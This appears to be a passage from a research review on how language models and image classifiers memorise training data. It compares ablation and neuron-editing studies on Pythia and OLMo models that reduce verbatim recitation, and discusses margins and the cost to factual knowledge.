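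Ablation gives stronger evidence, but the results range from one attention head to hundreds. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) ranked the parameters of Pythia-1B by how much they had helped it learn 64 memorised passages. Zeroing 0.002% of the parameters, fewer than 20,000, stopped the model from reciting the passages and barely affected its performance on other text. Disabling a single head in the first layer left the model able to recite only six of the 64, but did more harm to its performance on other text. The same search found no such head in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more.

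The head is more likely a shared step in recitation than a store of the text, since one head is unlikely to contain dozens of unrelated passages. Eichin and colleagues also interpret it as a shared mechanism. Their analysis of training supports this, because learning the passages involved parameters throughout the model, most of all in the lower layers.

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, instead removed heads that were redundant for predicting ordinary text. In Pythia-2.8B, removing 396 of 1,024 heads cut the number of passages recited from 20,000 to 2,875, while perplexity on a standard benchmark improved slightly, from 7.6 to 7.3. Removing the same number at random cut recited passages to 4,326 but raised perplexity to 18.3. Removing a different set of heads, chosen on another benchmark, also reduced recitation substantially. Recitation therefore seems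 to depend on many heads that are redundant for ordinary prediction, although in a smaller model one head can block it.

### Comparison with image classifiers

The studies agree most clearly on false labels. The addition model learned the true answers before the false ones, as the image networks of Stephenson and colleagues did. Its hidden layers still contained the true answers after it had learned the false ones, as Ketha and Ramaswamy found for image networks. The curvature edit also recovered most of the true labels in a vision transformer. In all these cases, the network memorises by overriding a rule that it still partly computes.

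The studies also agree that memorisation is spread across a network. Maini and colleagues found no single layer that stored the false labels in image networks, and Dankers and Titov found the same for text classifiers. Du and colleagues and Eichin and colleagues add evidence that memorising involves many parts of a language model, although the last step may be concentrated in a few of them.

The counts of neurons are much harder to compare. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) made about three quarters of 634 passages unrecoverable from OLMo-7B with at most five edits per passage. Each edit changes what one neuron adds to the output. Maini and colleagues had to remove a similar number of units, five, for a mislabelled image, but each of Hakimi and colleagues' edits pushes the model away from a particular token instead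 of only removing a neuron's contribution. In one case they show, removing the neuron left the recitation intact. They also chose the positions in the passage where the edits would be most effective.

The same caution applies to *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026), which reports that suppressing one early neuron selectively impaired a model's recall of facts about a person or other entity in 131 of 200 cases. The researchers suppressed the neuron by multiplying its activation by a negative number, which reverses the activation's sign instead of only removing it.

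Small margins could explain why removing a few features changes the answer for a mislabelled image, but recited text has large margins. In Pythia-2.8B, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro found that the average margin, the gap between the two highest token scores, was 8.8 on memorised passages and 2.0 on other text. After they removed the heads, the margin on memorised passages fell to 3.6, still larger than on other text. These margins are too large to explain why recitation is fragile, but the need to get every token right can explain it.

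Removing memorised content can also harm a language model, whereas a classifier improves when it loses randomised image labels, because these are nearly always wrong. A language model's memorised passages and facts are often correct and useful, and OLMo lost factual knowledge along with its recitations. The recitation tests also do not compare each model with one that never saw the passage. Such a model would probably have correctly completed some of the passages that Dentan and colleagues call guesses, and under Feldman's definition those passages are not memorised.
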